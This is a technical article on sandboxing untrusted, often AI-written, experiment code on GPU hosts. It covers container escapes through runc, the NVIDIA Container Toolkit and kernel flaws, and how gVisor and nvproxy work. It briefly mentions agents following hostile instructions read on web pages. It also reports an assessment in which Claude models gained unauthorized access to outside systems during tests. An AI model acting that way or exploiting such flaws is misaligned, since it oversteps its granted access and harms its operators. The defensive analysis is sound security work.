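# Sandboxed runtimes for untrusted experiment code on GPU nodes

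## Experiment code, GPU nodes and what has to be protected

A sandboxed runtime is software that runs programs on a shared machine behind a stronger boundary than an ordinary container provides. A container is a group of processes that has its own files and its own list of running programs but shares an operating system with everything else on the machine. The best-known sandboxed runtimes, gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker, appeared in 2017 and 2018, largely so that cloud providers could run code from many customers side by side.

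AI developers run experiments around the clock on machines full of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. Much of the experiment code is new, comes from outside, or is written by an AI system. The same machines hold datasets, access keys, and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are often very expensive to produce. Sandboxing the code is difficult because sandboxes work by keeping code away from the hardware, and GPU work needs a lot of contact with it.

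### One job on an eight-GPU host

Take a single experiment. A researcher submits a job that trains an existing language model further on a new dataset. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, places it on a host with eight GPUs and gives it four of them. Another team's job has the other four. (Schedulers usually call such a host a node.)

The job consists of a training script, a few dozen outside software packages and a model file that the researcher downloaded as a starting point. An AI agent wrote most of the script. To do its work the job also receives some access:

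- a service-account token, a string that identifies the job to storage and other services, and that works for anyone who presents it;
- a checkpoint directory, which looks like an ordinary folder inside the job but sits on shared storage, and which holds saved weights from this run and from the team's earlier ones;
- a network card, because the other half of the job runs on a second host and the two halves must exchange results after every training step.

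This setup is ordinary. The job needs the token to fetch its data and the directory to avoid losing days of training in a crash.

### How the job reaches the hardware

On its own, the script can do little more than arithmetic on the host's main processor. To open a file, send data over the network or start another program, it needs the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. The script makes a request, known as a system call, and the kernel checks permissions, operates the hardware and returns the result. A program in an ordinary container makes these calls directly to the host's kernel, just as a program outside a container does (Lacasse, 2018, *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*).

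The kernel operates each type of device through code called a driver. Part of NVIDIA's GPU driver runs inside the host's kernel with the kernel's privileges, so a serious bug in that part can give an attacker control of the whole machine, even if the rest of the kernel is sound.

Programs can use a disk mostly by reading and writing, but a GPU also needs commands for tasks such as reserving its memory or setting up a queue of work. Programs send these commands with an ioctl, a system call that carries a device-specific command to a driver. Ioctls are hard to police because only the driver interprets them, and the rest of the kernel sees little more than a command number and an address. An operator can't block them all without disabling the GPU, but allowing them all exposes everything the driver does in response.

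Copying every batch of training examples through the processor would be slow, so the driver gives the GPU an address in main memory and the GPU fetches the batch itself. This is called direct memory access (DMA). Network cards use it too, and some can transfer data directly between the memories of two machines (RDMA). The checks that stop one program from reading another's memory apply to code running on the processor, not to devices. A GPU or network card given a malicious address could therefore overwrite the operating system's kernel, unless separate hardware called the IOMMU limits which addresses the device can access.

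### Containers, virtual machines and the runtimes that combine them

All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which also keeps them apart, so one exploitable flaw in it can expose them all. Lacasse reported in 2018 that many security experts advised against running untrusted programs in containers, because the programs can still reach so much of the system.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) describes the usual arrangement on Linux. A host program, the virtual machine monitor, creates the machine and presents devices to it. It does this through ioctl calls to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that handles virtualization. The guest (the operating system and programs inside the machine) runs directly on the processor in a special mode. When the guest attempts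 something this mode does not allow, control passes back to the host, which handles the request and resumes the guest. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to get through the monitor or KVM to reach the host.

The separation also hides the job from security tools that watch the host for suspicious programs. With QEMU, a widely used virtual machine monitor, each virtual machine appears on the host as one process, and the programs running inside it are not visible. Someone has to install equivalent tools in the guest.

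Kata Containers runs containers inside a slimmed-down virtual machine, so users can keep their container tools. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor with very few virtual devices, designed to start small machines quickly. gVisor instead intercepts the job's system calls and handles them in a second kernel, which runs on the host as an ordinary unprivileged process.

Kata Containers, gVisor and Firecracker all became public within twelve months. The OpenStack Foundation announced Kata on 5 December 2017 in *kata containers project launches to build secure container infrastructure* (2017), which presented it as a combination of two earlier projects, Intel's Clear Containers and Hyper's runV. Google released gVisor on 2 May 2018. Kata's first full version followed on 22 May, with upgrade advice for users of the two older projects in *Kata Containers 1.0.0* (Ernst, 2018). Amazon's cloud division,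 AWS (2018), announced Firecracker on 26 November. Firecracker was meant for serverless computing, in which customers supply short pieces of code and never manage a machine. AWS wanted it to have the security boundary of a virtual machine and the small size of a container.

GKE Sandbox, a service that runs gVisor on Google's managed clusters, first supported NVIDIA GPUs in version 1.29.2, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation. Kubernetes 1.29 was released in December 2023, more than five years after gVisor's debut. RDMA still does not work in GKE Sandbox without special arrangements, which matters for the example job.

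### How a job gets its runtime

Even when a host has a sandboxed runtime installed, jobs still have to be assigned to it. Many clusters do this through Kubernetes, a widely used open-source container scheduler. Kubernetes (2018) introduced RuntimeClass for this purpose in version 1.12, after projects such as Kata and gVisor had given operators a choice of runtimes.

Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* describes how to set up a runtime and assign jobs to it. An administrator first configures the runtime on each host and gives that configuration a name, called the handler. The administrator then creates a RuntimeClass, a small record that links a public name, such as "sandboxed", to the handler. A job's specification selects the runtime by giving the public name in its runtimeClassName field, and the Kubernetes agent on the host starts the job's containers with that runtime. If only some hosts have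 the runtime, the record can also direct jobs to those hosts.

If the specification names a runtime that does not exist or that the host cannot run, the job fails, which is the safe outcome. But if it names no runtime, the job starts without an error message under the default one, which on most clusters is an ordinary container. In the example, one missing line in a file that the researcher (or the AI agent) wrote would leave the job using the host's kernel directly.

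Kubernetes recommends that only administrators create or change RuntimeClass records. This protects the definitions but does not make job authors use them, so an operator who wants to require sandboxing needs another rule that adds the RuntimeClass field to jobs or rejects jobs without it. The rule will probably need exceptions. For example, every cluster on the standard form of Google's service must keep at least one group of hosts with the sandbox switched off, and jobs that should be sandboxed must not run there.

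### Whose code is untrusted

Code is untrusted when the people responsible for the host cannot vouch for what it will do. The researcher in the example may be honest and still submit untrusted code.

The simplest case is a hostile insider, an employee who writes a job to steal weights or spoil a colleague's results. Insiders know where the valuable files are and can make a theft look like a normal experiment. Someone who has stolen an employee's account has the same permissions but knows less. They will probably explore first, by listing directories and trying the account's token on one service after another, which gives defenders more activity to notice.

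An attacker who poisons a package needs no access to the company. They add hostile code to a library that many people install, and the code runs with the permissions of each job that imports it. Since the attacker may not know where the code will end up, it makes sense for the code to look for things that are valuable anywhere, such as tokens and keys, and send them out.

Model files are a less obvious source of untrusted code, because people think of them as data. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can call almost any function. A malicious file could therefore compromise the example job in its first few seconds, before training starts. Google Cloud lists using third-party libraries and working with large third-party datasets and models among the AI uses that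 suit its sandbox.

A careless script, with no attacker behind it, might delete the wrong directory or use so much memory that a neighbouring job dies. It is very unlikely to escape the sandbox by accident, though it could crash the host by triggering a driver bug. Most of the protection against it comes from ordinary measures such as memory and processor limits, which Google Cloud also recommends for sandboxed containers.

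Code from AI agents can resemble any of these. It may contain an honest mistake, install a poisoned package that the agent picked, or follow hostile instructions that the agent read on a web page. Agents can also produce a great deal of code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), a report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. From July to September, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the prospectus, Claude's tasks include experiments, the processing of training data and automated evaluations, which are much like the job in the example.

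Agents also change their code in response to errors as they work, so the script a person approved in the morning may not be the one running by the afternoon. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August 2026. At that scale, people cannot realistically read all the code before it runs. Monitoring can catch some problems, but the machine and the job's permissions have to limit what the job can damage.

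### What is at stake

The host is the first thing to protect, because an intruder who controls its kernel controls nearly everything else on the machine. The intruder can read other jobs' memory, steal their tokens, or crash the host.

Besides stealing from the other team, an intruder could alter its training data or results. This could go unnoticed, because a model that comes out slightly worse than expected looks much like an ordinary failed experiment. The owner of stolen weights may never notice the theft either, since copying leaves the originals in place, and repairing the host can't recover a copy that has left the company. Stolen credentials, such as the service-account token, can extend the damage beyond the machine to any storage or service that accepts them.

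Firmware, the software stored on a device itself, also needs protection. GPUs, network cards and the small controllers that manage servers all have it. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and still be there when the next job runs, which is a serious risk on hosts that switch users several times a day.

### Breaking the boundary and using granted access

If the example job installs a poisoned package, the package might send the GPU driver a malformed ioctl, trigger a memory error and take over the host's kernel. This is called an escape, because the code has broken the boundary around it. The package might instead steal the weights while every boundary works as designed, by reading them from the checkpoint directory and uploading them over the job's own network connection.

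A sandboxed runtime is meant to stop code from breaking its boundary. What the code can do without breaking it depends on which files, services and network destinations the operator has opened to the job, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the open internet.

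The security advantage of sandboxed runtimes is hard to measure. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer compared how heavily different platforms use the host's kernel, and were surprised to find that Kata and gVisor made more system calls to it than ordinary containers did. By that measure they have the larger attack surface, meaning more code that an attacker could reach and exploit. They concluded that any security advantage must come from defence in depth, the need to break several layers in turn. This is a real advantage that a count of calls doesn't measure. An untrusted program in an ordinary container makes the calls itself and chooses what goes into them, whereas under gVisor the calls come from gVisor's own kernel, which an attacker has to subvert before choosing them freely.

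A job can also escape the sandbox through a service it is allowed to use. The example job needs its checkpoint directory, and on a Kubernetes cluster, a storage driver outside the sandbox may mount that directory. Google Cloud warns that such drivers can have privileged access to the host, and that an exploit in one can compromise the entire node.

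## What an ordinary container separates and what it shares

A Linux container is one or more ordinary processes that the kernel restricts in several separate ways, since Linux has no single container feature. Docker, Kubernetes and similar tools usually start these processes and set up the restrictions through runc, a small program that is Docker's default runtime. runc starts the job's first process from an image, which is a packaged set of files and settings that is often downloaded.

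### The restrictions on a container

Namespaces control which processes, mounted file systems and network interfaces a process can see. The kernel keeps a separate list of these for each namespace. If the script in the example job lists the running programs, the other team's job does not appear. The script's top directory also belongs to the image instead of the host. A user namespace separates accounts in the same way, so a process can be root inside it, the administrator account that passes most permission checks, while the host treats it as an ordinary user. User namespaces are optional, and without one, root in the container is the same account as root on the host.

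Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources processes can use. They also restrict which device files a container may open. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer describe namespaces and cgroups as the two main features behind runc's isolation, but two other features limit what a process may ask the kernel to do.

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 permissions called capabilities, and a container normally gets only some of them, even when it runs as root. For example, the network tool ping traditionally needs a capability called NET_RAW, which Google Cloud withholds from sandboxed containers unless the job's specification includes it.

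A seccomp filter checks each system call before the kernel acts on it. The filter can read the call's number and arguments, but if an argument is a memory address, it can't read what is stored there. For an ioctl, the filter can therefore check little more than the command number.

Many hosts add mandatory access control through AppArmor or SELinux, which enforce rules that an administrator sets and that root inside the container can't override. The kernel checks these rules just before it opens a file or creates a network socket, so they apply whichever system call the process used.

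### What every container shares

Containers share the kernel that enforces these restrictions, along with some of the kernel's data. When a process reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, so that later reads are faster. Two containers built on the same image files read the same cached copy.

Containers also share device drivers, including the GPU driver. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA driver to reach a container and then some of the software that runs the company's virtual machines. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the company did not name the flaw.

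The software that sets up containers is easier to overlook because it mostly finishes before the job runs. Google Cloud notes that it often runs as a privileged user with access to most of the host kernel's system calls. It needs these privileges to create namespaces and mount file systems. It also has to process images supplied by others, and a hostile image can contain a link where the software expects a plain file.

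### How a GPU container starts

A container has no access to a GPU by default. On NVIDIA machines, the usual way to provide access is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs and libraries on the host. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced how the toolkit's older mode works with Docker.

Docker turns the user's request into a definition of the container, which normally goes through a manager called containerd to runc. With the toolkit installed, NVIDIA's runtime program receives the definition before runc does and adds a hook, an instruction to run a particular program partway through set-up. Then runc carries out the first steps of set-up and runs the hook, which adds what the job needs to use the GPU. Finally, runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the training script.

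According to *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* by Edera, which sells a competing way to isolate GPU drivers, the hook gives the container device files for the GPU, for general driver control and for memory shared between GPU and processor. It also adds NVIDIA's driver libraries from the host and cgroup rules that let the container open the device files. The libraries come from the host because they must match the version of the driver in the host's kernel. The job can then send ioctls straight to that driver.

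The hook runs with high privileges on the host, before the container's restrictions are fully in force, and it handles files that the user chose. An attacker who can manipulate the hook can use the host's privileges without breaking a namespace or finding a kernel bug.

Since version 1.18.0, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit has generated a specification for each container by default, according to ThreatCluster's *SUSE and openSUSE Release Critical nvidia-container-toolkit Update*. The specification uses a standard format, the Container Device Interface (CDI), and lists the files and hooks that a device needs. This avoids some fragile older code, but a privileged program still prepares the container.

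### Escapes through runc

In January 2024, runc's maintainers announced a security flaw, CVE-2024-21626. While setting up a container, runc opened a directory on the host and failed to close it in time. According to LWN, a Linux news site, a container could hold on to that open directory and use it to reach the host's whole file system. The maintainers' announcement, *runc* (Sarai, 2024), rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and offered no general workaround except running only trusted images and never using one of runc's commands.

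Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025. They involve /proc, a directory whose files mostly expose the kernel's state. Writing to some of these files changes how the whole host behaves, so runc hides the dangerous ones or makes them read-only. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that two of the flaws let an attacker put a link in place of a file that runc was about to mount, which left a dangerous file writable. The third, CVE-2025-52881, redirected runc's own writes. Each flaw could let an attacker crash the host or fully escape the container.

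These attacks need an untrusted image or an unusual arrangement of mounts. A Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, can set up such mounts, so an operator who vets every downloaded image could still be exposed when an AI agent writes a Dockerfile and builds it on the host. Other runtimes had similar flaws. Sarai called these mistakes easy to make, and understood that the developers of crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, were also preparing fixes.

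The 2026 case was much milder. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes how a malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a fixed set of links in a host directory. The advisory rated its severity 3.3. Podman (an alternative to Docker) and containerd were exploitable, but Docker was not. The flaw arose because runc again followed a link planted in the image.

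### Escapes through the NVIDIA toolkit

In September 2024, Wiz discovered CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked where certain library files were inside the image, then mounted those files a moment later. A malicious image could change what those locations referred to between the check and the mount, so the toolkit could end up mounting the host's entire file system inside the container.

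That mount was read-only, but it would still have exposed the example host's stored credentials and other local files. Wiz used it to reach Docker's control channel and, through that, took over the host. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases an attacker could take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presents Wiz's work with Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problem.

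NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so anyone who updated in September was still exposed in February. The fix restricted mounts whose source was a link, but Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, reported that an attacker could get round this with shared storage and careful timing. Yupeng credited the discovery to Lei Wang of Huawei.

Exploiting CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, required no careful timing. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traced the flaw to a hook that inherited environment variables from the image. These are named settings that programs read when they start, and an attacker could use them, with a three-line image recipe, to make the hook run hostile code as root on the host.

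Yupeng had recommended CDI mode as a way to avoid the February flaw without updating. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the July flaw affected only CDI mode. An operator who followed the advice and kept the old version would have avoided the first container escape but become exposed to the second, which nobody had yet published.

CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use error, followed on 1 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists it with a score of 8.5. It could lead to code execution and higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so updating is the remedy. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) gives the versions for the original flaw, and the table lists them with the others.

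| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21626 | January 2024 | runc 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | 1.1.12 | Sarai; LWN |
| CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 | November 2025 | all earlier runc versions | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
| CVE-2025-52565 | November 2025 | runc from 1.0.0-rc3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
| CVE-2026-41579 | June 2026 | runc before the fixed versions | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
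| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | toolkit up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely | CERT-EU |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | toolkit 1.0.0 to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Yupeng |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | toolkit up to 1.17.7 (before 1.17.5, CDI mode only) | 1.17.8 | Wiz |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | toolkit up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Red Hat |

According to the advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database, runc 1.1 and older got no patch for the November 2025 flaws because the project no longer supported those versions.

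### Escapes through the Linux kernel

The kernel flaws that matter most here let an ordinary user become root. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a severe one, CVE-2026-31431 or "Copy Fail", which affected Linux kernels going back to 2017. A bug in the kernel's encryption code allowed any user who could open a certain type of socket to alter files in the page cache (Docker, 2026). The file on disk stayed the same, but every process that read it got the altered version. An attacker could become root by altering a program that runs as root.

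If both jobs in the example use the same base image, a poisoned package in the first job could alter a library in the page cache, and the other team's job could then run the altered code. A later check of the files on disk would find nothing wrong.

The fix is a kernel update, but an exploit was public before many Linux distributions had the update ready. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reported on 1 May that a working exploit was already circulating. Ubuntu still had no patched kernel when Docker described its own countermeasures on 27 May. According to Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, an AI system found the flaw in about an hour of scanning.

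By July, Copy Fail was one of nine entries for 2026 in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*. All nine had patches and public demonstration code, and attackers were actively exploiting Copy Fail and "Bad Epoll". In October, *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) described a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's virtual-switch code that gave local users root access.

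Attackers also exploit old flaws. CVE-2022-0492, a bug in cgroups themselves, lets code escape from a container to the host. Linux developers fixed it in 2022, yet the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned in June that attackers were exploiting it on machines that still lacked the fix. GPU hosts may be particularly likely to go unpatched, because a new kernel usually requires a restart, which interrupts training.

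### What hardening would have stopped

Engineers often say that containers are not a security boundary. The developers of LXC, an older container system, make a narrower claim. According to Sarai, they consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from them as security bugs. Wiz says containers are not a strong barrier and should not be the only one. The published flaws make it possible to check how much a well-configured container would have helped.

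User namespaces offer the best protection. They would have blocked attacks using the two November 2025 runc flaws that exposed files in /proc, provided the host's root account was not available inside the container. The host would have treated the process as an ordinary user without permission to write to those files. Rootless containers, in which runc itself also runs without root privileges, would have blocked most of the redirected writes in CVE-2025-52881. User namespaces would have reduced the damage from the January 2024 flaw but not prevented the escape.

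dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a lab test of Copy Fail on the rootless Podman set-up that runs build jobs for GNOME, a Linux desktop project. The kernel blocked the attacker from gaining root. But user namespaces do not give each container its own page cache, so other jobs that read the same files are still at risk.

User namespaces also create a security risk, because they give ordinary users access to kernel functions that normally only root can use. Eventus Security describes a 2026 flaw in the kernel's packet filter, CVE-2026-23111, that lets any user who can create a user namespace become root on the host. An operator can limit this risk by creating the namespace on the job's behalf and preventing the job from creating more. With that precaution, the benefits of user namespaces outweigh the risk, and runc's developers strongly recommend them to everyone.

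Running the job as an ordinary user inside the container would have blocked the same two /proc flaws, as long as the job also couldn't start programs that run as root regardless of who launches them. Training scripts rarely need root, so this restriction would disrupt few jobs. It would not have prevented Copy Fail, which any ordinary user could exploit.

Seccomp filters only block what their developers thought to forbid. Docker's default filter allowed the socket that Copy Fail needed. Docker blocked that socket in version 29.4.2, but Linux also has an older system call, socketcall, that passes the socket type through an address in memory, where the filter can't read it. Docker therefore blocked socketcall completely, which broke networking in many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored socketcall and used AppArmor and SELinux rules to refuse the socket when the kernel creates it. Hosts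 with neither AppArmor nor SELinux remained exposed until they got a new kernel.

Mandatory access control would have stopped some of the November 2025 flaws, depending on the system and profile in use. Docker's default AppArmor profile would have stopped CVE-2025-31133 but not CVE-2025-52565. SELinux would have stopped CVE-2025-52565 but not CVE-2025-31133. An attacker could get past either system by combining these flaws with CVE-2025-52881, which could switch off both protections.

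These measures do little about the toolkit flaws, because restricting the training script can't stop an attack that succeeds before the script starts, through a program outside the container. Operators can update the toolkit, turn off hooks they don't need and restrict which images may run on GPU hosts. Restricting images is hard when experiments constantly use new software.

The slogan is too strong, because a container with its own user namespace, no root and up-to-date access rules would have prevented several of these escapes, and many operators do not use all three. Such a container still depends on one kernel and one set of privileged set-up programs, and researchers keep finding serious flaws in both.

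### Where a sandboxed runtime would have helped

A sandboxed runtime would have helped against the runc flaws, because runc would not have created the job's container. In Kata Containers, a program inside the virtual machine creates the namespaces and cgroups, as van Rijn and Rellermeyer describe. If that program had the same flaw, an attacker would gain control of the guest but remain inside the virtual machine. gVisor has its own set-up program, and its second kernel provides the /proc directory that a job sees. However, both runtimes have their own privileged code on the host, which could contain similar errors.

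For the toolkit flaws, by contrast, the benefit of a sandbox depends on where the toolkit runs. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also affected gVisor, because the toolkit ran on the host and could mount host files into the sandboxed container. Going on to take over the host through Docker did not always work without changes. With a virtual machine, the operator can install the driver and the toolkit inside the guest, so that an exploited hook damages only the guest. If the hook runs on the host instead, the attack can succeed before the virtual machine's boundary has any effect. Anyone evaluating a sandbox for GPU jobs should therefore check whether the hook runs on the host or in the guest.

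Sandboxed runtimes help most against kernel flaws, because the job's system calls no longer go directly to the host's kernel. After the Copy Fail kernel flaw, the security company Bugcrowd advised operators who run untrusted code on shared kernels to move it to gVisor or microVMs. An attacker could still use the flaw against an unpatched guest kernel, but would become root only in that guest. Sandboxing protects only partly against GPU driver flaws. Google Cloud says its gVisor-based sandbox still protects against Linux kernel flaws but does not cover all flaws in the NVIDIA driver.

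Virtual machines still depend on KVM in the host's kernel, and KVM has flaws too, such as "Januscape", one of the nine entries in the Wisconsin list. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a kernel flaw that let a guest read the host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers used the flaw to run code on the host only in laboratory tests.

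## gVisor: a second kernel between the code and the host

gVisor places a second kernel, a program called the sentry, between a job and the host. The sentry does most of what a Linux kernel does for a program, such as tracking its open files, processes and network connections. It is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors found in Linux's C code.

Programs need no changes to run under gVisor, but some do not work. gVisor's *Applications* page warns that some Linux features will always be missing, and that the only real way to tell whether a container runs is to try it.

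### How gVisor handles a file read

When the training script in the example job reads a file of training examples, it makes a system call with the usual instruction, which hands control to the host's kernel. But gVisor has attached a seccomp filter to the job's processes. gVisor's *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (2024) explains that such a filter can trap a call as well as allow or reject it.

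gVisor's filter traps the call. The kernel does not carry out the read, and instead sends the script's thread a signal, which makes the thread jump to a handler that gVisor has placed in the same process. The handler writes a request into memory that the process shares with the sentry, and the thread waits.

The sentry looks up the call in its own table and checks whether the script may read the file. If the sentry needs data from the host's disk, it requests it from a separate process, the gofer. *What is gVisor*, from the container platform vendor Northflank, describes the gofer as a proxy that handles host files so that the sentry need not access them directly. The sentry then copies the data into the script's memory, and the script continues as if Linux had handled the call.

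To do this work, the sentry makes some calls of its own to the host's kernel rather than simply passing on the job's calls. A second seccomp filter, which gVisor applies to the sentry when the sandbox starts, limits which calls it can make. gVisor's *TPU Support* page uses an older Linux flaw, CVE-2022-0185, to show how the two layers work together. Exploiting the flaw requires namespace and capability calls, which the sentry handles itself, so an attack from the job never reaches the vulnerable code in the host's kernel. If an attacker had already taken over the sentry, the filter would block those calls.

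An operator who puts a seccomp filter on an ordinary container instead of using the sentry can make the filter only as strict as the program inside allows. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* points out that a program that depends on a broad call such as ioctl may be impossible to filter securely, and that a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. The sentry is a single program whose needs its developers know, so they can write a tight filter for it. GPU support makes that harder because the sentry must then send ioctls to a large and complicated driver.

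### Systrap and the KVM platform

gVisor's developers call the part that intercepts system calls a platform. The method in the file example is systrap, which became the default in mid-2023, when it replaced a slower method based on ptrace, a Linux feature for debugging programs.

With systrap, the job's code runs in ordinary host processes that the sentry controls. According to gVisor's *package systrap*, the signal handler in each process deals with memory faults and arithmetic errors as well as system calls, so the sentry also receives events that a normal kernel would have to handle.

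Running a filter and delivering a signal for every system call takes time. On Intel and AMD processors, programs usually make these calls with the same short sequence of instructions, which loads the call's number and enters the kernel. Systrap can replace this sequence with a jump to a function that contacts the sentry directly, as gVisor's release post for systrap (2023) explains. This does not weaken the boundary, because the filter still traps any call that reaches the host's kernel.

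The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features instead. The job runs as an unprivileged program inside a virtual machine, and the sentry acts as both the guest's kernel and the virtual machine monitor. When the job makes a system call, the processor switches to the sentry's code in the guest. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, it has no virtual disks or network cards and does not run a copy of Linux.

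gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends the KVM platform for physical machines and systrap for hosts that are themselves virtual machines, where running one virtual machine inside another is slow. Google's cloud attaches its GPUs to virtual machines, so a GPU host there falls into the second group. For CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs, the KVM platform has a more basic problem with memory addresses, which the section on unified memory below explains.

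### How a GPU command reaches the driver

The sentry can replace much of Linux because the behaviour of Linux system calls is public and stable. It can't replace NVIDIA's driver in the same way, since the driver operates real hardware through a private interface. nvproxy, the part of gVisor that handles NVIDIA GPUs, therefore checks the job's commands and forwards them to the driver on the host. When gVisor's developers announced it in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (2023), they had tested only some PyTorch programs, on four types of GPU. (PyTorch is the most widely used library for training models.)

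gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for nvproxy, explains the method. PyTorch calls CUDA, whose libraries open NVIDIA's device files and send ioctls to them. Inside the sandbox, the sentry provides these device files. Each time the job opens one, the sentry opens the real device file on the host.

The driver represents things such as an area of GPU memory as objects. Each object belongs to a class, which determines what it can do, and programs refer to it by a number. To create an object, CUDA sends an ioctl with the address of a parameter block, a small area of memory that holds the details of the request. The block names the class and usually contains the address of another block with settings for that class. Under gVisor, the request goes through these steps:

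1. The sentry checks that it knows the ioctl, then copies the parameter block from the job's memory into its own.
2. It reads the class from the copy. If it knows the class, it also knows the layout of the other block and copies that too. Otherwise it refuses the request.
3. It changes the addresses in its copies to point to its own memory, and sends the ioctl to the host's driver.
4. The driver creates the object and writes the results into the sentry's copies. The sentry copies the results back to the job.

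Copying before checking also prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, the kind that worked against the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in 2024. A malicious job could send harmless parameters and have another thread change them just after the check. With nvproxy, the change would have no effect because the driver reads the sentry's copy.

The design document proposed building the list of known commands by recording what real CUDA programs send. A minimal program used 14 different ioctls for the main part of the driver. The interface is larger than that count suggests, because one of the 14 is, in the document's words, "essentially another level of ioctls", with its own command numbers inside the parameter block.

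By April 2026, nvproxy had specific checks for 183 of these inner commands, but it forwarded two other groups without examining their contents. That month, ibondarenko1 proposed a change to gVisor's code, titled *nvproxy*, that would refuse both groups, pointing out that a job could use them to send the driver up to 1 MB of arbitrary data at a time. ayushr2, one of gVisor's regular developers, agreed with the aim. Programs for driver version 525 had needed the commands, however, and ayushr2 had not tested whether current CUDA programs still did. gVisor's developers could not write proper checks for the contents either, because NVIDIA does not document these commands. The proposal was still open when ayushr2 replied.

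Before any of this can happen, the container needs the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's libraries. The design document describes NVIDIA's Container Toolkit as the simplest way to provide them. The toolkit would still have to change files on the host, because the sentry needs the real device files. Because gVisor relies on the toolkit, the container escape that Wiz found in 2024 could affect gVisor too.

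### Why the data takes another route

Programs transfer training examples and model weights through mapped GPU memory, not in ioctls. Mapping makes part of the GPU's memory appear at a range of the program's own addresses, so the program can read and write it with ordinary instructions.

CUDA sets up a mapping in three steps. It first opens a device file again to get a new connection to the driver. It then sends an ioctl over an existing connection, and the driver records the mapping's details with the new connection. Finally, CUDA calls mmap, the system call that creates mappings, on the new connection. The driver accepts the ioctl and the mmap call from different processes, so the sentry can send the ioctl while the mapping appears in the job's process.

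Once the mapping exists, the job can use it without making system calls, so gVisor has nothing to intercept. This is faster because the sentry does not have to copy every batch of data, but it also limits what nvproxy can check. CUDA submits work to the GPU through mapped memory, so nvproxy can control how a job sets up the GPU but does not inspect the programs the job then runs on it.

The GPU can also fetch data from the job's ordinary memory by DMA. CUDA gives the driver the data's address, and the driver pins that memory so that Linux does not move or reuse it while the GPU may need it. Under gVisor, this address would be wrong because the ioctl comes from the sentry, where the job's addresses don't refer to the same memory. The sentry therefore temporarily maps the same physical memory into its own address space and gives the driver the new addresses. It removes this mapping after the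 ioctl but keeps the memory reserved until the job frees it.

### Unified memory and the KVM platform

A CUDA program normally copies data between main memory and GPU memory explicitly. With unified memory, the program uses one address for the data, and the driver automatically moves the data to whichever processor, CPU or GPU, tries to use it.

The sentry can't imitate this by giving the job an ordinary buffer and copying data when needed, because it can't detect when the GPU tries to read something. The job has to map the driver's unified memory directly, as it would without gVisor.

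NVIDIA's driver also requires each piece of unified memory to appear at the same address in every process that maps it. This causes little trouble with systrap because the job and the sentry have separate address spaces, so the host's kernel can map the memory in the job's process without mapping it in the sentry. A few operations, such as reading a file straight into unified memory, need a workaround because the sentry can't access that memory.

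With the KVM platform, the sentry has to map the memory into its own address space before passing it to the job. If the sentry already uses the required address for something else, the job can't map the memory.

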